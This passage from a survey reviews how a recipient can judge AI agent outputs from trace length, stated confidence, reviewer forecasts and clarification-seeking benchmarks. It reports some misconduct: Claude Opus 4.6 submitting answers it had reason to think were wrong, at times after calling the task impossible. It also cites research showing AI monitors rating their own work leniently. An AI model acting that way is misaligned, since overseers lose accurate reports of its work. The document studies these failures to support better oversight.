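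Wang's data include only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the same-puzzle comparison is between different models. It doesn't show that a model's longer attempt at a puzzle is more likely to be wrong than its own shorter attempt.

Failed model traces on H-ARC also contained 0.43 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than successful ones of comparable length, so hesitation can give some indication of failure beyond what length gives. On the relational task, though, failed traces stood out for repetition rather than hedging.

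### Commitment time and total length

Early commitment and long traces could both be warning signs without contradiction, because a model can settle on an answer early and then write at length. Commitment time measures how much the model wrote before its answer stopped changing, while total length also includes everything it wrote afterwards.

Suppose the same model produces two traces for the same question:

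| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Words before settling | 400 | 1,200 |
| Words after settling | 3,600 | 300 |
| Total words | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Commitment point | 10% | 80% |

The model did three times as much work before settling in trace B as it did in trace A. A recipient who takes length as a sign of care would miss this, and would trust trace A and think trace B was rushed. Trace A has two warning signs, because it is unusually long and the model settled early.

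The example also shows a weakness in measuring commitment as a percentage of the trace, as most of the probing studies do. If the model had settled after 1,200 words in trace A too, the commitment point would be 30%, which would still look early compared with trace B only because the model kept writing for longer afterwards. The amount of work before commitment is therefore worth checking as well as the percentage.

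Real traces often resemble trace A. Zhai and colleagues stopped 1,880 correct traces after each step and made the model answer. Depending on the model and benchmark, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model could first give the right answer. Even on the hardest MATH-500 problems, the figure was 46% to 85%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the model could answer correctly after one step in at least half of the traces, so the models may not have needed to reason at all on many of these questions. The forced answer could still change later, so these figures don't exactly measure commitment points.

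Braun and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length separately from the model's commitment to its answer. They asked Gemma 4 simple questions, such as the colour of snow, and had it answer with no reasoning. Then they filled the reasoning section with counting, in some cases from 1 to 20,000, and confirmed that the model would still give the same answer. Several measures of uncertainty still changed greatly. Measures that add up uncertainty over every token rose with the padding, much as multiplying confidence across an agent's steps can produce a score that only reflects the number of steps.

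Continuing to write can do harm, as in traces Lee and colleagues describe where the model reaches the right answer, reconsiders and ends with a wrong one. On hard problems, their small Nemotron model was right 88% of the time when it finished within 2,000 tokens and 0.6% of the time when it used 10,000 to 25,000.

### Length in coding agents

Coding agents show the same overall pattern. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs by SWE-agent were 12.6% longer than successful ones on one benchmark and 18.5% longer on another. For OpenHands, another coding agent, the differences were 31.0% and 82.5%.

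Controlling for the task can reverse the link between longer runs and failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs tended to be longer when they compared each agent's own runs across tasks, but successful runs tended to be longer when they compared different agents on the same task.

Both comparisons are flawed. An agent's failed runs tend to be on harder tasks, which take longer. Agents that succeed where others fail tend to be stronger, and they may take more steps because they test their work more thoroughly. A recipient would learn more by comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task.

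The reversal suggests that some agents stop too early. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents succeeded more often when they gathered more context before editing and validated their changes more. These habits depended on the agent rather than the task, so an agent that tests little on easy tasks will probably test little on hard ones too.

Runs with these differences can still take a similar number of steps. On a task that required changing a single line of code, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and one using GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks, and its fix worked. The GPT-4 agent found the right file but edited it many times, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

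According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel found that failing coding agents tend to repeat cycles of actions without adapting. The study also found that steps where the agent's action didn't match its stated reasoning were rare but strongly associated with failure.

### Using length as a flag

Length is most useful when a recipient compares runs of the same model on similar tasks. Correct traces on MATH-500 averaged 21 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 62 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, so a 60-step trace would be very long for DeepSeek-R1 but ordinary for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Dividing a run's length by the model's median length is better than dividing it by the average, which a few very long runs can distort.

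If earlier outputs have been checked, the recipient can compare the error rate of the model's longest runs with that of the rest to see whether length predicts errors for that model. If the longest runs fail much more often, as DeepSeek-R1's did, unusual length is a good reason to check an output more closely. If they don't, as with Qwen3, the recipient can ignore length.

If an agent that normally fixes a bug in 20 to 40 steps takes 110, the recipient should look for repeated actions, numbers the agent kept recalculating, and an early answer that it later dropped. Length alone is not a reason to reject the work, since even among DeepSeek-R1's longest traces, 44% ended in the right answer.

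If the agent took only 8 steps, the recipient should check whether it read the relevant code and ran the tests. If it did both, the bug may just have been easy to fix. A short run that did neither needs checking, but so does a long one, since Mehta's agents made the same wrong fix in 7 steps and in 50.

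## Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed

Anyone who can send an agent a message can ask how likely it is to succeed, without needing a reasoning trace, repeated runs or access to the model's internals. The answer depends on when they ask, whom they ask and how they word the question.

A forecast before the work can help someone decide whether to give the agent the task. A forecast during the work can help them decide whether to stop the run, and one afterwards can help them decide whether to trust the result. They can question the agent that does the work or a fresh reviewer, a separate agent that took no part in it. They can also ask the reviewer either to confirm that the work is correct or to look for bugs first.

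Confidence may not be the best thing to ask for. *Beyond Confidence*, which covers 12 models and 38 tasks, found that models' ratings of effort and ability predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did, especially for open models and harder tasks. The agent studies below all asked for confidence.

### Coding forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues compared most of these options on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and fresh instances of the same model estimated each model's chance of success.

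Before the agent started work, a reviewer could read the task and the code. While the agent was working, the reviewer saw the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, the reviewer saw the finished patch in place. A second version of this last prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate. None of the reviewers could run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
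|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the forecasts were far too high. Across models and methods, reviewers estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the failed attempts, but less than a 30% chance for only 11% of the successful ones. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

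The AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.64, so the forecasts were also poor at distinguishing failures from successes. These figures are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For example, the AUROC of 0.64 for Claude's forecasts before the work has a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78.

All three models were slightly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success before the work than in the ordinary review after it, even though they had less information beforehand. The differences aren't statistically significant, but Kaddour's team suggests that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option without looking it up. After seeing a patch that looked sensible but failed,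 the reviewer gave 82%.

Doubt during the work was no more useful. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. Claude's average fell from 58% at the first check to 17% at the last, below its actual success rate. These drops did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones, whose average confidence stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's confidence fell further in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

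One possible reason is that a patch looks incomplete three quarters of the way through whether or not the agent will finish it properly. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the midpoint and stayed there.

### When looking for bugs helps

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast by roughly 12 to 15 points. This improved calibration for all three models, but the forecasts were so overconfident that anything else that lowered them would have improved it too. To find out whether the prompt added information, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far forecasts fell for patches that failed and for patches that passed.

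| Model | Fall for failing patches | Fall for passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points |

With GPT, the prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount, so it didn't help identify the bad patches. With Gemini and Claude, it seems to have added information, although neither difference is statistically significant.

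The prompt helps when it leads the reviewer to a flaw it would otherwise have missed. In one task, a library website had to return a new kind of identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, tidy change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. A specific bug is more useful to the recipient than a lower number, because they can check whether the bug is real.

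If the aim is only to lower the estimates, recalibration is cheaper. Kaddour's team used Platt scaling, which fits a curve of the form σ(ax + b) to past forecasts x and their outcomes, then uses it to correct new forecasts. For GPT, this reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt reduced it to 0.30. The bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

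The 0.01 is less impressive than it looks because GPT's forecasts barely separated good patches from bad ones. A well-fitted curve would move nearly all of those forecasts close to 35%, much like the constant forecast described earlier. Recalibration also depends on new tasks resembling the old ones. A curve fitted to tasks with a 35% success rate will probably produce forecasts that are too high for a harder batch.

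*Confidence Comes from Experience* describes a form of recalibration that can improve the ranking too. The method keeps a record of the model's past tasks, with the confidence the model stated and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it finds the 50 past tasks closest in subject and stated confidence, and calculates how often the model succeeded on them. Two outputs with the same 90% stated confidence can then get different scores if the model usually succeeds at one kind of task and fails at the other. The model also reads the matching cases and restates its confidence, which the method averages with the success rate.

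This requires plenty of checked outputs, which many recipients won't have. They can sometimes use another model's record instead, but this fails when the two models make different mistakes.

Asking several models does not replace such a record. Before the work began, Kaddour's three reviewers all predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, mostly because all three were overconfident. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

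Combining forecasts from before and after the work didn't clearly help either. Taking the lower of the two improved calibration over the ordinary review, but the higher one ranked GPT's and Claude's patches better, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.65. The choice depends on whether the recipient wants a realistic estimate or a better ranking.

### Confidence at the end of a research run

Li and colleagues got much better results by asking the agent itself. Their agents searched the web and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each tool call. The researchers tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The first two ask for facts that are hard to find online, and HLE asks expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times.

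Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC for the last score ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.85. For the two models where the team also measured agreement between the eight runs, the last score usually did better, and it needed only one run instead of eight. The agents were still overconfident at the end, with an average score of 65% when about 31% of the answers were right, but the scores ranked the answers well enough to be useful.

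Scores from the first half of a run were little better than chance, and even 90% of the way through, every signal averaged below 0.70. Li's team attributes this to path switching, where an agent abandons one line of search for another.

In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different clues, then rose to 95% when it found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels. The early scores were about searches the agent later dropped, so they had little to do with the final answer.

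The team detected changes of direction from phrases such as "try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Before the last change, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in every combination. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because steps after the last change of direction are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence. The agent changed direction less often in HLE runs than in command-line coding runs (1.3 times against 2.1 on average), yet its early confidence was a weak predictor of success on HLE and a fairly good one on the coding tasks. Changes of direction are therefore probably only part of the reason.

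The wording of the question could also partly explain the weak early scores. The main prompt asked how likely the next step was to produce useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. However, the early scores were still weak when the researchers tried two prompts about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks.

### Restarting after a doubtful answer

The final score can help the recipient decide whether to run the agent again. When Li and colleagues flagged every run that ended with a score below 90%, they caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. The average failure rate was 62%. At those averages, 100 runs would produce about 54 flags, 47 of them on failed runs. About 15 of the other 46 answers would be wrong, so accepting only unflagged answers would lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 62% to roughly a third.

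The same threshold was almost useless at the halfway point. It caught 96% of the failures because it flagged nearly every run, and 64% of the flagged runs failed.

The researchers then compared two ways to act on low confidence. One paused the agent during the run whenever its confidence fell below 80% and told it to reflect and make a new plan. The other let the run finish and, if the final confidence was below 90%, restarted from scratch with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. It allowed up to ten runs in total. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate with both models and on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with each retry.

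This is good evidence for restarting doubtful research runs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of when the agent is asked. A restart also discards the failed search and rules out an answer, which might help even if the final score were less informative.

Watching what the agent does may give a better early warning than asking it how likely it is to succeed. In a small test on BrowseComp, a second model checked GLM-4.7's runs for repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this check had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better signal, at 0.93 against 0.81.

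### Why final confidence works in one study and barely in the other

Even if coding work is harder to judge than research, that alone can't explain why the AUROC was 0.85 for research but only 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary reviews of coding work. Li and colleagues also tested three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and final confidence had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 there.

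Whether the agent can see that it has failed may matter more. A research agent often knows that it hasn't found anyone who fits all the clues, and an agent at a command line sees the output of its commands. But a patch can look correct and still fail tests that the reviewer hasn't seen. *Confidence Comes from Experience* offers some support for this. It excluded two simulated environments, one for household tasks and one for shopping, from its main comparison because failure there was so easy to recognise that self-assessment already worked about as well as it could.

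The studies also questioned different agents. Li's agents could see the whole run, including every dead end, whereas the reviewers of finished work in the study by Kaddour and colleagues saw only the task, the patch and the code. But seeing the run doesn't seem to be enough to predict success well. Kaddour's midway reviewers saw everything up to that point and had AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.64, compared with 0.66 to 0.78 for Li's agents at the midpoint of the command-line tasks.

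A model may be lenient towards its own work, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a way to test this. A model rates an output right after producing it, in a later turn that identifies the output as its own, or as a proposal with no named author. Control runs keep the output the same and change only the label. According to the paper's subtitle, AI monitors "go easy on themselves". Such leniency would make an agent's own scores too high, but it can't explain why those scores ranked outputs better in Li's study.

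Kaddour's team looked for the same bias in a sample of 25 and got a mixed result. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Kaddour's team interprets the first result as self-preference. But both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment, so both ratings may reflect better patches.

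The studies also used different models, closed ones from late 2025 in one and open ones in the other, but that can't be the whole explanation either. Rabanser and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.5 well calibrated on GAIA when they asked it about its own completed work. But on SWE-bench Pro, fresh reviewers running on the same model overestimated its success by 34 points.

The most plausible explanation combines visible failure with access to the evidence, but neither study separates the two. A direct test would use the same patches and the same model, and vary only whether the judge did the work, saw the full log or could run the code. *Confidence Comes from Experience* comes close to this test by comparing agents' own scores with those of a separate judge on the same model. But its judge reads the whole run, so the comparison can't show how much worse a reviewer judges when it sees only the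 patch.

### Combining confidence from many steps

An agent that reports its confidence at every step gives the recipient a list of numbers. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested four ways to turn the list into one score: the last number, the average, the lowest number and the product.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives the chance that the whole run succeeds only if the steps are independent and all of them must succeed. An agent's steps aren't independent, and a run can succeed even if some of them fail. The product also shrinks with every step. An agent that states 95% confidence at each of 30 steps gets 0.95³⁰ = 0.21, while one that states 80% at each of 5 steps gets 0.8⁵ = 0.33. The product ranks the second agent higher even though it was less confident at every step.

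To see how much this matters, Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplied those instead. Another test ignored confidence altogether and used 1 divided by the number of steps. The table gives the range of AUROCs across three ways of prompting the agent:

| Benchmark | Product of real scores | Product of random numbers | 1 ÷ number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
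| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 0.900–0.962 | 0.916–0.944 | 0.957–0.991 |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 0.781–0.879 | 0.712–0.814 | 0.735–0.835 |
| REAL (copies of real websites) | 0.455–0.657 | 0.395–0.540 | 0.375–0.529 |

On ALFWorld, failed runs were much longer than successful ones, so any score that falls with each step looks like an excellent failure detector. An AUROC of 0.96 there is therefore almost no evidence that the agent's confidence predicts failure. On WebShop, the confidence scores beat the step count by 0.02 to 0.05 AUROC, so they added a little information beyond run length.

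The usual remedy is to take the T-th root of the product for a run of T steps. This gives the geometric mean, which would be 0.95 and 0.80 for the two agents above. Matsnev's printed formula includes the root, but the figures in the table seem to come from the plain product. The geometric mean of many random numbers is close to 0.37 however long the run is, so it couldn't have detected failures this well.

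Length can still be a useful signal, but a recipient can count the steps directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* found that step number and output length alone predicted success with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86 in three simulated environments. The same small agent's stated confidence scored 0.46 to 0.58 before any training. Anyone reporting a combined confidence score should therefore first compare it with a step count.

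In research tasks, using only the last score works best. Li and colleagues found that averaging the scores from all steps lowered the mean AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.71, and using the lowest score lowered it to 0.69. No method was best on all of Matsnev's benchmarks, so picking the best one after seeing the results will exaggerate how well it works.

Asking at every step may also distract the agent. In Matsnev's tests, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the prompt that asked for the most self-assessment, although a gap that small could be chance.

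A more elaborate option is to carry confidence forward from one step to the next. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) suggests the formula cₜ = δrₜ + (1 − δ)cₜ₋₁γ, where rₜ is the raw confidence at the current step, cₜ₋₁ is the previous combined score and δ is the weight given to rₜ. The factor γ falls below 1 when a tool returns something the model didn't expect. With δ = 0.4, a raw confidence of 0.9 and a previous score of 0.8, the new score is 0.84 if the last result was as expected (γ = 1), and about 0.50 if it was unexpected and γ is 0.3.

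Unlike the plain product, this score doesn't shrink just because the run is long. But computing it requires the model's token probabilities. Mao has also planned but not yet run the experiments with agents.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was in the same conversation where it did the work, and told it to consider things such as whether it had run into errors. They ran each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times.

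Discrimination has improved only on τ-bench, but it is still weaker there than on GAIA. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident outputs worked no better than keeping random ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence was somewhat useful, especially that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. The 26 τ-bench tasks are too few to measure discrimination precisely.

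All the models were severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models showed modest improvement. On GAIA, they were noticeably better calibrated, and Opus 4.7 consistently understated its chances. Some apparent overconfidence comes from wrong answer keys, which make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Calibration on τ-bench improved clearly when the researchers removed 24 tasks with known errors.

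GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, so it can help show whether agents are less confident on harder tasks. Both calibration and discrimination got slightly worse as the tasks got harder, with large differences between models. Claude's confidence stayed close to its success rate, so its confidence must have fallen as its success rate fell. For models whose calibration got worse, confidence may have fallen too little, as in the hard-easy effect.

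Kaddour and colleagues don't break their results down by difficulty, but the forecasts the models made before starting work can only reflect the task and the code. AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT and 0.64 for Claude suggest that these models had slightly more doubt about tasks they would fail. Gemini's average forecast was 99%, so its doubt can hardly have risen with difficulty. Matsnev found overconfidence on every benchmark but doesn't compare easy and hard tasks within them.

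Li and colleagues come closest to testing whether an agent's confidence predicts success beyond what the question's difficulty predicts. They grouped BrowseComp questions by how many of GLM-4.7's eight runs succeeded, then measured how well the model's confidence separated right from wrong runs within each group. Five steps after the last change of direction, the AUROC was 0.74 on hard questions, 0.82 on medium ones and 0.77 on easy ones. Difficulty therefore can't explain most of the link between confidence and success. However, the groups are fairly broad, so difficulty may still vary within them, and the paper doesn't report whether average confidence was lower on the hard questions.

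The small agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* had the opposite strength. After training that rewarded honest confidence reports, its confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but its confidence was less reliable for distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its confidence was mainly useful as an estimate of task difficulty, so it would add less for a recipient who already had a good estimate.

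A recipient can check whether an agent's doubt reflects only the difficulty of a task or also errors in its output by asking for its confidence on tasks the recipient has already graded. If its confidence is lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, the agent responds to difficulty. If, among tasks of similar difficulty, its confidence is also lower for wrong outputs than for right ones, that confidence can help the recipient decide which outputs to check.

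## Reading whether and when the agent asks for clarification

An agent can show doubt by asking the user a question, even when nobody has asked how confident it is. Silence on a hard task is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence, because the request may already contain everything the agent needs to know. A request to make a program run twice as fast, for example, can be very difficult but leave nothing to ask about. Easy requests can also lack necessary information. In an example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an agent preparing a quarterly report spends 30 actions on the wrong table before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The agent would have avoided this mistake by asking the user, but not by working harder.

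The missing information also has to matter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, describe an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose. Asking whether the user has to arrive by a certain time could settle the choice. They define the value of a question as

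value of asking = Q − V

where Q is the average result if the agent asks the question and then continues, and V is the average result if it simply continues as it sees fit. Suppose the agent would pick the right flight half the time on its own and every time once it knew the deadline. The question about the deadline is then worth 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the question about the airline is worth 0. An agent that ignores the answers gains nothing from either.

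Measuring Q and V takes repeated runs from the same point, so someone reading a log can't do it. They can still consider whether a different answer to a question the agent didn't ask would have changed the output. If it wouldn't have, not asking was harmless.

### Tasks with planted gaps

HiL-Bench (April 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps in a task that matter. Trinh and colleagues took 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries, and had people plant three to five gaps in each. They excluded any gap that an experienced developer could fill by guessing. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, which people would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California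 schools that names southern ones.

The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions at any time. A language model compared each question with the list of gaps and supplied the missing information if the question was specific enough. Otherwise it replied only that the question was irrelevant. The model recognised 91% of the questions that humans had labelled relevant, so agents occasionally asked a relevant question and got no help.

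Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks nothing at the start may therefore be behaving sensibly, and a recipient who rereads the request may miss the same gaps.

Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions with three measures:

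- Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap.
- Gap recall is the share of the gaps that those questions resolve.
- Ask-F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Recall is 4/5 = 80%, precision is 4/50 = 8%, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average would be 44%, which would reward an agent for asking many questions just to look careful.

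An agent that asks one relevant question about the same task has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. That is more than twice the score of the agent that asks 50 questions, even though four gaps remain and the output will almost certainly be wrong. So recall matters more than the combined score to someone receiving the output.

The table shows the results for the four models in the main experiment. Success means at least one correct result in three attempts.

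| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when the agent could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
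| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

With full information, the models succeeded on 67% to 91% of tasks (the lowest figure is 64% in the paper's text). When they had to decide whether to ask for clarification, they succeeded on 1% to 39%. The tasks were within their abilities, so most of the drop comes from questions they didn't ask.

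An agent needs to find every gap in a task. If it has a 61% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all the gaps in a four-gap task only 0.61⁴ ≈ 14% of the time. A good question in the log is therefore weak evidence that the agent noticed everything else it should have asked about.

Ask-F1 doesn't rank the models by success either. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest success rate.

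These results are already dated. On the benchmark's longer leaderboard, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 32% of the software tasks and resolved 55% of the gaps, compared with 1% and 27% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 15%. The leaderboard doesn't include the GPT-6 models or the Claude 5 generation.

### How different models fail to ask

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models tended to form a wrong belief and act on it without hesitation. On the database tasks, which had about four gaps each, GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.0 questions and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find places with "stable economic conditions". According to the accompanying notes, the database had no column for economic resilience, but the model wrote its query as if it had one.

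Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem and carried on regardless, though the evidence for this is thin. Trinh and colleagues report that in one class of failures on the database tasks, Claude submitted work it had reason to think was wrong in nine of 20 runs (45%) when it had no way to ask for clarification. The count was eight of 20 when it could ask, so the option made little difference. Claude sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and still submitted an answer.

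Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 on average, but only about a third were relevant. It averaged 2.7 questions on software tasks.

These failures look different in a log. Claude's doubts often appear there, so a recipient could find them by searching for words such as "impossible" or "not specified". A GPT run like the one above contains no such warning, so the recipient has to compare the agent's actions with the notes.

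### When the information arrives

Even a relevant question can come too late. Gulati and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by disabling the agent's question tool and supplying the missing information themselves, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model usually needed when it had the full request. The experiment covered 84 incomplete tasks, four models and more than 6,000 runs.

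Gulati and colleagues expected late information to be worth less, and they put a limit on its value:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t), or commitment, measures how much of the agent's work already depends on the missing information. Suppose that knowing the goal from the start raises the success rate by 40 points. If the agent learns the goal when C is 0.5, the gain is at most 20 points. If C is 0.9, the gain is at most 4 points.

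They expected the agent to become committed to a goal quickly, because the goal shapes every later choice. A missing input, such as which file to use, affects only the steps that need it, so commitment should grow more slowly and an answer from the user later on should still help.

In the formula, Gulati and colleagues define C as a share of the actions taken so far. If every action depends on the goal, C is already 1 after the first action, and the information would be worthless from then on. The limit makes more sense if C is the share of all the goal-dependent work in the run that the agent has already done. The limit also holds only if the agent can't undo this work, which is true of a sent email but often not of an edited file.

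The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one model on one task. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that require using tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains software repair tasks.

| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known from the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
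| 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 30% of the run | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50% of the run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 70% of the run | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 90% of the run | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never supplied | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through the run restored almost all of the lost performance, but by 70% it made no difference. The drop in benefit is large, but it comes from only 18 cases, of which 14 succeeded when the goal arrived at 10% and 7 when it arrived at 70%.

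Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input stays useful until about halfway. MCP-Atlas offers little support for this. The success rate was 0.36 when the information arrived at the midpoint and 0.33 when it never came, a difference of about one success in 28 cases. The result on SWE-Bench Pro is clearer, at 0.79 and 0.63 respectively.

The warning in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is also too strong. On SWE-Bench Pro, even goals supplied at the 90% mark raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. Some of these tasks needed only one action, so the "90%" message arrived at the first action, which makes late information look more useful than it is. Still, a coding agent can often revise a patch after a late correction, whereas a short chain of tool calls may be nearly over by the time the correction arrives.

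Late information also wastes work. On TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, 21.7% of the actions before the message were unnecessary when it came at 90%, compared with none when it came at 10%. Gulati and colleagues counted an action as unnecessary if it didn't appear in runs with the full request. This probably overstates the waste, because some of those actions helped the agent understand the task.

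They then gave three models a question tool and watched 100 sessions of each on office tasks with incomplete requests. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the run and Claude at 50%. Gulati and colleagues consider this too late to ask about a missing goal, but they base that judgement on the results from MCP-Atlas. On the office tasks, the timing of goal information made no clear difference, partly because the models rarely succeeded even with the full request.

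The paper also calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh when every task had something missing. GPT-5.2 did succeed in only 3% of sessions, though, compared with 11% for Claude. The paper suggests that Claude's questions may have been better, yet it describes GPT-5.2's questions as specific and Claude's as broad. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that asking more questions does harm.

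### Which gaps agents ask about

Agents notice some kinds of gaps in a task better than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six incomplete ones. The incomplete versions left the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent may open) either unclear or missing.

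The study paired five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by selecting the model's input text and carrying out its tool calls. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Problem with the request | Runs that asked | Runs that finished the task | Runs that finished and kept to the constraints |
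|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal unclear | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
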